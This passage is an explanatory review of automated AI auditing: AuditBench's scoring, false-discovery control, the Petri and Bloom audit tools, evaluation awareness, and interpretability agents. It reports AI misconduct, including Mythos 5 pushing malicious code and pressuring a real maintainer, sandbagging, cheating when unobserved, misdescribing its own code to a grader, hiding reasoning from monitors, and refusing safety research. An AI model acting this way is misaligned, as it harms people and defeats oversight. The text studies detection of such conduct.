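Planting a behaviour can also add unintended faults. A language model reviewed 11,060 of the agent's transcripts and found that in about a fifth of them, the target continued past its own reply and invented the user's next message. Almost all of these transcripts came from targets trained with KTO. The fault arose because, on average, 11.2 per cent of the training examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of the target's reply. An agent that correctly reported the invented messages would have been counted as guessing wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues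 corrected the data, retrained the affected targets and repeated the experiments.

### Ten guesses and no penalty for false accusations

An AuditBench run succeeds if any of up to ten guesses is correct, with no penalty for wrong ones. The agent's instructions encourage it to submit close to ten and to include guesses it is less confident in. An agent that already knew the 14 behaviours could submit ten at random without examining the target and succeed 71 per cent of the time, which is more often than agents succeeded with any tool in the comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 isn't given the list, but AuditBench is public, and later models may have seen it in training.

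The score therefore measures how often the agent finds the fault, but not how often it makes false accusations. Every target also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark never tests whether the agent would clear a model that has none. A real auditor has to find faults and also clear models that have none. A developer who received ten allegations about each new model, at most one of them important, would have to investigate all ten again.

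In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a target describe its own learned behaviours. AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs with the add-on, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead may now be smaller, since the best scaffolded tool has a rate of 58.0 per cent on the current targets. Despite this success rate, the add-on often reports behaviours from its own training examples that the target doesn't have, especially when researchers apply it to the original model.

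The same paper gives one measure of the false reports. The add-on mentioned something like sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on certain tests, in 33.0 per cent of its reports on two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag. It also did so in 15.8 per cent of its reports on similar AuditBench targets, which don't sandbag. If one model in 50 sandbags, a single such report raises the probability that the model does from 2 to only about 4 per cent. Comparing the rates over many reports would be more informative, but that requires clean models to compare against.

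The two sandbagging models come from an auditing game that did include clean models. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), human auditors had to tell them apart from three harmless decoys and classified only one of the five models correctly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent did better, identifying three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagging neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and the test included only two clean models. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

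### Measuring false discoveries

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured what AuditBench leaves out. The false discovery rate is the average share of reported behaviours that are not real:

FDR = E[ false reports / max(all reports, 1) ]

Researchers tested five methods in which a language model decides what to report, including one based on AuditBench's agent. The tasks were to find patterns such as a model writing longer recipes in French than in English, or an image generator drawing too many cats of one colour. The researchers checked each reported pattern by querying the target model another 100 times. They estimated false discovery rates of about 0.4 to 0.95, depending on the method, meaning that roughly 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false.

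These tasks concern small statistical tendencies, which are easy to see in a few examples even when they don't exist, so the rates may not apply to AuditBench's behaviours. But the methods reported a pattern when the agent judged the evidence sufficient, without a statistical test, and that mistake could occur in any audit.

Madras and colleagues added such a test. The agent uses half its queries to propose patterns, and the other half go to testing them on new outputs. Each test produces an e-value, which is like the money someone would have after betting one dollar against the claim that the pattern is absent. If the pattern is absent, the average result is at most one dollar, so a large e-value is evidence that the pattern exists. The procedure then sorts the patterns by e-value and keeps the top k, where k is the largest number that satisfies:

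k · E₍ₖ₎ / K ≥ 1 / α

E₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest e-value, K is the maximum number of patterns the agent may propose, and α is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. Suppose K is 10 and α is 0.1. Four patterns with e-values of 25 all pass, because 4 × 25 / 10 is 10, which equals 1/α. If only one pattern has strong evidence, its e-value must be at least 100 to pass.

This brought the false discovery rates down to around the 10 per cent target, but the methods made 36 per cent fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of this loss with DISCO, a method that bases the threshold on the number of patterns tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance.

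A test of this kind would suit an auditing agent because it checks each accusation against new outputs from the target. It would show only that a pattern is real under the prompts tested, and someone would still have to decide whether the pattern is a fault. Llama 3.3 70B had quirks before anyone planted a behaviour in it, so the agent could correctly report one of these and still fail on AuditBench.

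### A model does the marking

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an easier task than the judges that reward investigator models, because it receives the correct answer and only has to compare descriptions. It is told to reject vague guesses. But each run includes ten guesses, so if it wrongly accepted even 1 per cent of incorrect guesses, it could pass about 10 per cent of runs that had found nothing.

Such errors would raise every tool's score and might leave the ranking unchanged. But they would distort it if one tool led the agent to write broader guesses than another. People could check this by marking a sample of the lists without knowing which tool the agent had used.

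Claude models also wrote the transcripts and documents used to plant the behaviours, and one of them writes the prompts for the scaffolded tools. This may make it easier for the agent to think of situations where the behaviours appear. Repeating the test with an agent and helper from another developer would show how much this affects the results.

### Planted faults and unplanned ones

Planted faults are probably easier to find in one respect, because narrow training of this kind tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, while a fault that arises during ordinary training may be more diffuse. For example, when the researchers gave the target model in the auditing game no prompt, 2.4 per cent of the texts it wrote revealed something about the reward-model errors. One of the researchers said this was purely a result of how they had trained it, and that the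 rate would be about zero if the same documents had been part of its original training data.

Planted faults may be harder to find in another respect, because AuditBench's targets are trained not to confess, whereas an accidental fault may appear openly in ordinary conversations. Success rates on planted faults therefore can't be used to estimate, even roughly, the probability of finding accidental ones.

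Kane and colleagues tried their own method on both kinds. They train a model briefly on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small fraction of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more easily. They divide the behaviour's score after this limited training by its score after training in which all the trainable weights can change. The method distinguished the original Qwen model from all seven AuditBench targets that had passed their check, although the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours.

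For an unplanned fault, Kane and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that produce this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the trainable weights free to change, the measure was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. An auditor can use this method without knowing what triggers a behaviour, but has to suspect the behaviour first. An auditing agent could suggest behaviours to look for, then use the limited training to test for them without relying on the target's self-reports. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

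## Auditing agents used on models whose faults are unknown

Developers audit a new model before releasing it, when nobody knows what faults the audit should find. Anthropic has used the auditing tool Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one language model acts out a situation for the target model, and another reads the transcript and scores the target's behavior.

### How Petri works

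A Petri audit starts with a seed instruction, a plain-language description of a situation to explore. A seed might describe an office assistant that finds signs of fraud in a company's accounts. The auditor model turns this into a conversation. It writes the system message that gives the target model its role, plays the user, invents tools such as an email account, and makes up their results. Anthropic also lets the auditor write the opening words of the target's reply, or roll the conversation back and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception of the user. Researchers read the most interesting transcripts and revise the seeds.

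The auditor invents everything the target receives. This makes the audit safe, because the target's emails are never delivered, but the result depends partly on how well the auditor simulates an office.

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with 111 seeds and added 70 more in *Petri 2.0* (2026). It later handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, the third, which is a joint project with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. PyPI's *recent updates for inspect-petri* (2026) dates release 3.0.3 to 23 April 2026, and Meridian Labs lists further changes since then.

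For the results in *Petri 2.0*, two auditor models each ran all 181 seeds on every target, and three judge models scored each of the 362 transcripts for each target. Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. But the announcement gives only average scores, and doesn't compare the judges with each other or with human readers. Such a comparison matters most for rare faults, because when a fault is rare, most of the transcripts that even an accurate judge flags can be false positives.

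### The choice of seeds

Suppose a target lies in half of the conversations where it has a mistake to hide. If 10 of the 181 seeds create such a situation, it lies in about 3 per cent of transcripts, and if 40 do, it lies in about 11 per cent. Anthropic calls the mix of seeds largely arbitrary and advises readers to use the scores only to compare models. But the mix can affect comparisons too. If one model tends to deceive customers and another tends to deceive its supervisors, which one looks more honest depends on how many seeds test each kind of deception.

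An audit will probably miss a fault that no seed touches. For example, *Petri 2.0* added seeds that cover collusion between AI agents, which an audit with the original set would have had little chance of finding. Anthropic suggests testing draft seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This quickly shows whether a seed works, but it may favour seeds that catch the faults of older models over seeds that catch new faults.

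Bloom, another tool from Anthropic, starts from a behaviour instead of a situation (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). A researcher names one behaviour, and the tool generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs and how severe it is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues found that Bloom's scores correlated strongly with their own hand labels. Bloom also reliably told ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These are better checks than *Petri 2.0* offers for its judges, but they are also easier to do when there is only one behaviour to label.

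Petri and Bloom suit different stages of an audit. Petri might turn up an unexpected lie, and Bloom could then measure how common such lies are across fresh scenarios. Bloom only works once someone has named the behaviour to look for. AuditBench's agent found planted behaviours slightly less often when it had Petri's transcripts, so the transcripts don't always help another auditor.

### What a clean result is worth

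An audit may find nothing because the model is sound or because the search was poor. How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the same audit would have caught a real fault. Suppose one new model in five has a serious fault and the audit never reports a fault in a sound model. If the audit catches 90 per cent of faults, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 20 to about 2 per cent. If it catches 10 per cent, the probability falls only to about 18 per cent.

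Nobody knows this detection rate for a new model. Running many conversations helps find only faults that are common in the chosen situations. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would have about a 4 per cent chance of appearing in a set of 362 transcripts, yet it would occur about 100 times in a million conversations with users.

An incomplete search can look complete, as Anthropic found when it checked whether Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which had missed a set of transcripts where Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident in the missed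 transcripts.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is useful evidence of how reliably the scan catches such incidents, because a scan that caught only half of them would find all four just one time in 16. However, all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan, so they are weaker evidence that it can catch other kinds.

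Planted faults can serve the same purpose in an audit of behaviour, with the limits that AuditBench revealed. It would also help to have a second team repeat the audit with different seeds and a different auditor model, and to check whether the target ever faced a real choice. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants on safety research and found no confirmed sabotage. But two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused to engage with the work. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so the runs with refusals are weak evidence that these models wouldn't sabotage research.

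Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe faults that are both pervasive and unknown. One is based on the alignment assessment, and another on experience with earlier models. These two arguments are probably not independent, since a fault that the audits tend to miss could have gone unnoticed in the earlier models too.

### Editing an incident and replaying it

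When an audit or an accident reveals bad behaviour, someone still has to explain it. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It had stated that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

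The obvious explanation for the attack is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the information the model had and running it again. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue its task with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer.

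After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The edits changed what the model said about the maintainer but not what it did, which is strong evidence against the obvious explanation. Someone who had only interviewed the model would have misjudged how it would act.

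The researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which they rightly find concerning. The other 22 samples also matter for the explanation, because the explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, while 16 facts about the victim stopped none.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engages in motivated reasoning, meaning it favours conclusions that allow it to continue its task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave reasons that didn't support its answer. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers recorded favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

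That pattern supports the researchers' hypothesis, but the maintainer was real, and people may find it easier to spot a bad argument for a false conclusion than for a true one. The researchers also compiled the list of invalid reasons themselves. It would help to run a replay in which the maintainer really was part of the exercise. If the model still leaned towards "simulated", the bias would be harder to attribute to the choice of case.

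The replay was a simulation, so a target might dismiss an edit as part of the simulation. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment for this reason. Their evidence about the cause is also indirect, because they had little information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

Anthropic published its own account the same day, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which counts unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement isn't fully independent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Improved training could explain it, or the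 models could have realised they were being tested.

### When the target suspects a test

AISI's evidence on this question comes from a larger experiment built with Petri. Järviniemi and colleagues generated 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. They measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the written reasoning of models that did not try.

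| Target | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason stated for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
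| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros should be interpreted differently. GPT-5.5 sometimes prepared an attack but mostly cited practical obstacles, so an easier opportunity or a more capable successor might produce a different result. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack, and its stated reasons were the right ones. But the newer Claude models also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of samples. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

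Suspicion can also inflate a result, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would avoid if it thought they were real. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent result may overstate what it would do outside a simulation. AISI still recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had wrongly called a real person simulated.

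In one test in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic's own figure is 43 per cent, but it measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how far the model internally treated the situation as a test. The 43 per cent are transcripts where the judge connected this to a concrete choice by the model. The equivalent figures for three earlier Claude models were 36, 35 and 32 per cent.

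cheema objects that these numbers don't indicate whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems fair. The judge's verdict that suspicion shaped a choice is itself an explanation of the model's behaviour, and the direct way to test it is to change the suspicion and run the model again.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment close to this. It used a task with an obvious way to cheat, and compared runs with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, released alongside Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covers a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work tentative. Fable 5.2 may also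 have suspected a test without the line, in which case even 34 per cent could understate how often it cheats when it has no such suspicion.

The same author nearly drew the wrong conclusion from another test. Fable 5.2 appeared to cheat on almost none of the tasks, and where the grader did report cheating, the model's account of its work made the grader seem faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code. A person who checks a grader by reading the tested model's explanations can therefore overrule the grader when it is right.

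Counting stated suspicions has a similar problem, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of AISI's findings, reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. They still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and the tests don't measure how often models do it without being told to.

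### More realistic scenarios

*Petri 2.0* tries to make the target less suspicious that it is being tested by making the auditor's inventions more believable. Some clues, such as the target's unusual authority, are essential to the test, but others, such as implausible user behavior or inconsistent tool results, can be avoided. Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target receives it and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems unrealistic. Researchers also rewrote the seeds by hand, adding concrete names and background and making the opportunities for misconduct subtler.

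On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced stated suspicion by a median of 21.7 per cent, the classifier alone by 37.2 per cent, and the two together by 47.3 per cent. These are relative reductions, so with both in use, a model that had voiced suspicion in 60 per cent of transcripts would still do so in about 32 per cent.

Anthropic expected unspoken suspicion to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. The researchers revised the scenarios based on what models stated, so they may have favoured scenarios that models find suspicious but don't comment on. Measurements of internal activity like those for Mythos 5.2, taken before and after the changes, could show whether this happened.

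Rates of misconduct stayed about the same for most targets, but several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that this was probably because some targets had missed the opportunities, which now came later and among more mundane material. An audit should therefore record whether the target noticed the opportunity, and exclude the runs where it didn't when calculating how often it refrained from acting.

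According to Anthropic, the third version of Petri makes tests more realistic by giving models the system prompts and surrounding software they have in real use. AISI's replays were realistic because they started from the record of a real incident, which left the auditor less to invent.

### Who supplies the auditor and the judge

In many audits, one developer supplies the target, the auditor and the judge. A judge might be lenient towards models from its own family. It might also reason in similar ways and accept the same bad arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

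*Petri 2.0* used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to score the same transcripts, so comparing their scores would measure leniency directly. For example, the Claude judge might give Claude models an average deception score of 0.10 while the other judges gave them 0.16. If the averages for GPT models were 0.20 and 0.21, the Claude judge would be more lenient than the others by 0.06 on Claude models and 0.01 on GPT models. That 0.05 difference would suggest favouritism, although only human ratings could show whether the Claude judge was too lenient on Claude models or the other judges were too harsh. Readers can't make this comparison because *Petri 2.0* doesn't report the scores by judge.

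Moving the audit to another organisation solves only part of the problem. AISI had no product to protect, but it used Petri with an Anthropic model as the auditor, including when it tested that same model. Handing Petri to Meridian Labs gives the software an independent owner, but it still needs somebody's language models to act as the auditor and the judge.

Limited access also restricts what outside reviewers can check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's argument using only the company's internal report. Such a review can find gaps in the argument, but the reviewers couldn't rerun the audits it relies on. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The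 reviewers expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

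## Agents that experiment on a network's components

Auditing a model through conversation can show that it misbehaves, but not which components of the network are responsible. Some agents investigate components directly by measuring how each one responds to chosen inputs, altering its output while the network runs, and writing a description of what it does. These descriptions are hard to check because nobody designed the component for a particular job, and there is usually no correct answer to compare them with.

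### MAIA

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced MAIA in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. To their knowledge, it was the first agent that works with images and has tools for experimenting on other networks. MAIA consists of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, and a library of functions that GPT-4V can combine in short programs. A user might ask what makes a certain neuron in an image classifier respond. The neuron outputs a number for each image, called its activation, and MAIA often starts by looking up the 15 photographs with the highest activations. If these show bow ties, MAIA can have an image generator draw a bow tie on a dog and on a child, or have an editing model replace the bow tie with a plain shirt, and then measure the activation again.

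Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether MAIA's descriptions predict how neurons respond to new images. For each description, a language model chose the seven best and seven worst fits from a shared pool of 42 ideas for images. An image generator drew them, and the researchers measured the neurons' activations. Images that fitted MAIA's descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than images that fitted descriptions from MILAN, an older method that describes a fixed set of photographs in one pass. MAIA often did about as well as human experts with the same tools.

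The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons whose behaviour they knew, such as one that responds to a dog only if there is a leash. People who knew what each neuron did preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73 per cent of the time, and to an expert's 53 per cent of the time.

MAIA's experiments are limited by the quality of its tools. The image editor sometimes failed to remove an object as instructed, so an unchanged activation could mean either that the object didn't matter or that it was still there. MAIA also tended towards confirmation bias and drew conclusions from small samples. Its developers say it needs human supervision.

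A comparison by another group was less favourable to MAIA. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to mark which photographs fitted each description, and estimated how well the marks correlated with the neuron's activation across a whole image collection. This also tests photographs that activate the neuron weakly. If a neuron responds to all dogs, the description "dalmatians" may fit the photographs that activate it most strongly, but it won't fit those of other dogs. For 200 neurons in two networks, MAIA's average correlation was 0.12, compared with 0.19 for Linear Explanations and 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect, which are both simpler methods.

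Oikarinen helped develop both of the simpler methods. The image model that supplied labels for Linear Explanations also helped choose the photographs that the workers marked, and this may have favoured that method. But MAIA also did no better than the other two methods in the comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because MAIA focuses on the strongest activations and its descriptions vary in quality from neuron to neuron.

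### How one sentence passes through GPT-2

Later agents work on language models, where researchers often study components larger than neurons. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which every layer updates. Components called MLPs transform the numbers at a single token, while attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and copies information mainly from the tokens with the most weight. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour.

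The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published an account of how GPT-2 small finds it. In the summary below, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9:

1. At the second "John", heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
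2. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 use this signal to steer later heads away from "John".
3. At the final "to", heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend to "Mary" and copy the name, which makes it the most likely next word. The account calls them name movers.

Other heads detect the repeat in a second way, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the probability of the name they attend to.

Researchers test such claims with activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from a different input. To test head 9.9, they could change the end of the sentence to "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer is "John". They would run GPT-2 on this version and save the head's output at the final "to", then run the original sentence with the saved output substituted at that position. If the probability of "Mary" falls, the head was helping to produce that answer, and if it rises, the head was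 suppressing that answer.

If the patch doesn't change the model's output, the head may be irrelevant, or its output may carry the same relevant information for both sentences. Another head may also have compensated for the change. One patch is seldom enough to determine what a head does, so researchers usually try several replacement sentences.

### An agent repeats six published analyses

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that experiments on a network's components. The agent uses Claude Opus 4.1 and receives 20 example prompts and one component of a circuit that people have already located. It can read attention weights, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which converts a component's output into the words it favours. After each round of results, the agent writes several hypotheses and plans experiments to choose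 between them. When it has described every component, Claude groups those with similar descriptions.

The researchers compared the results with six published analyses, which covered the Mary-and-John task in two models and four other tasks: completing acronyms, choosing a later year, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component in each run. A judge, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to a role in the published analysis, and the researchers counted how often the judge picked the right role. They also measured how well the agent's groups agreed with the published groups.

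The agent's explanations came fairly close to the human accounts, but overall they were no better than those from a much simpler baseline. For the baseline, the researchers ran a standard set of experiments on ten prompts, with randomly chosen replacement sentences for patching, and had Claude interpret all the results in a single pass.

The agent's experiments were often sensible. For head 9.9, it tried sentences about talking instead of giving, sentences with three people, and one in which a company sends a proposal to a client. The baseline could not follow up a result in this way. But a well-tested description scores no higher than an untested one that matches the same published role. The score is also coarse. In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 carries structural information and that patching it does not transfer a specific name, which fits poorly with a head that copies names.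 A judge choosing among six roles could still match this description to the name movers, because it also mentions promoting the recipient's name.

### Doubts about the published answers

When the agent disagrees with a published account, the account may sometimes be wrong. One account describes head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent did not find this pattern consistently. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples from a large collection of ordinary text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The head may behave more regularly on the sentences in the original analysis, in which case the name describes only its role in one task.

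The account of the box task has a similar problem. It labels 40 heads as value fetchers, which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it. In a test on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and the rate for individual heads ranged from 2 to 90 per cent. For one head, the logit lens's top word was a wrong object from the prompt in 66 per cent of examples.

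The patching results fitted the published account somewhat better. Replacing a head's output raised the probability of the right answer by at least 1 per cent in no more than 18 per cent of examples, so these heads seldom worked against the right answer, though this does not show that they all helped. An agent that described some of them differently would lose marks even if its description were correct.

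### Memory and good guesses

An agent can also agree with a published account because the account was in its training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any tools, it named 16 of the 18 heads in their list and assigned each to its published role. The two it missed lower the probability of a name. It also wrongly included two other heads among those that detect repeats.

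GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, though with more mistakes. The agent's summaries can begin with the head's number, as the one for head 9.9 does. If the judge received that number, it could have chosen the published role from memory instead of from the description.

The agent's reports showed little sign of this. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, it mostly avoided the original terminology, and it still made mistakes. Someone reading only the reports would probably have concluded that Claude had worked out the roles from the experiments. One of the few clues came from the baseline, which called head 9.9 a "name mover".

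Claude said it did not know the published circuit for the box task, but it could still guess roughly how one would work. It guessed that some heads connect each object to its box, others find the box mentioned in the question, and later heads retrieve the object. The published account is broadly similar. Few tasks have published circuits, and those circuits tend to use the same kinds of head, so a model that knows the field can often guess well without an experiment.

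Some of the published roles are also easy to guess. In the task about years, all eight attention heads have one role and all four MLPs have the other, so an explainer can guess a component's role from its type. In the box task, the value fetchers fill 40 of the 64 places in the published groups, so an explainer that gave every head this role would be right about 62 per cent of the time. A score is evidence of successful experiments only if it is well above what such guesses would achieve.

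### Adding noise to the results

To find out whether Claude was relying on the experiments or on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2. They shuffled each result at random and gave Claude a mixture:

(1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result

Claude receives the true results when α is 0 and only shuffled ones when α is 1. An explainer that worked purely from memory should do equally well at every value of α. For both the agent and the baseline, accuracy hardly changed until α rose above 0.7, when it dropped substantially.

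The drop shows that memory alone cannot explain the scores. Accuracy may have stayed stable up to 0.7 because Claude used memory to compensate for the damaged evidence, or because the evidence was still good enough.

A rough calculation shows that the second possibility is realistic. Suppose a head gives the right name a weight of 0.85, and each prompt's weights are shuffled separately. With α at 0.7, the right name still has a weight of about 0.26. A random token may have about 0.6, but that token changes from prompt to prompt, while the right name stands out a little in all of them. With α at 0.9, the right name's weight falls below 0.1, which is hard to tell from the other tokens in a short sentence. Even an explainer with no memory of the circuit could therefore do well up to an α of about 0.7 and then fail.

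A more direct test would be to give Claude the results for one head under another head's number. Claude would be using memory if it described the head with that number, and using the evidence if it described the head that produced the results.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. They exchange two parts of the heads separately: the KQ weights, which determine where a head attends, and the OV weights, which determine what it copies from there. After each swap, they compare the model's probabilities for the next token with the original ones. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is:

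dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ · ( √JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV )

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of probabilities is 0 when they are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, reaches 1 when they have no outcome in common. The researchers average the distances over 40 examples.

As an invented example, suppose GPT-2 gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. Swapping the KQ weights of heads 9.9 and 10.7 might change these to 0.7 and 0.3, because both heads attend to the same name. Swapping their OV weights might reverse the original probabilities, because head 9.9 promotes the name and head 10.7 suppresses it. The two terms would then be about 0.10 and 0.53, and the distance about 0.31. The two kinds of swap are separate because heads can attend to the same place but have opposite effects on the output.

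The silhouette score then measures whether heads are closer to their own group than to other groups. For each head, a is the average distance to the rest of its group, and b is the average distance to the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. A grouping's score is the average over its heads and lies between −1 and 1. Random groupings score below 0 because b comes from whichever other group is nearest.

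| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

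The published groups beat random ones on every task, which suggests that the test detects something real. The agent's groups also beat random ones, but on average they are less coherent than the published groups, and again no better overall than those from the single pass. The best runs score higher than the published groups on three tasks. But each was chosen from fifteen groupings by the same score on the same examples, so its result would need to be confirmed on new examples.

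Even the published groups score only 0.02 to 0.21. One reason may be that heads can have the same role without being interchangeable. A head in layer 3 receives information that three layers have already processed, so its weights may not work in a layer 0 head, even if both heads detect repeated names. The test can also make two heads appear to do the same job when they don't, because swapping them changes little if neither has much effect on the answer.

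The test doesn't measure whether a description is true. If the agent grouped the three name movers correctly but described them as heads that detect commas, the score would be the same. The test also can't detect unsupported claims added to a description. After finding that head 9.9 responded to people but not to companies, the agent wrote that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested. To check the wording, a researcher still has to derive a prediction from it and run another experiment. Haklay and colleagues present the swap test as a proof of concept that addresses only some of the problems they found.

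### Circuits built from known programs

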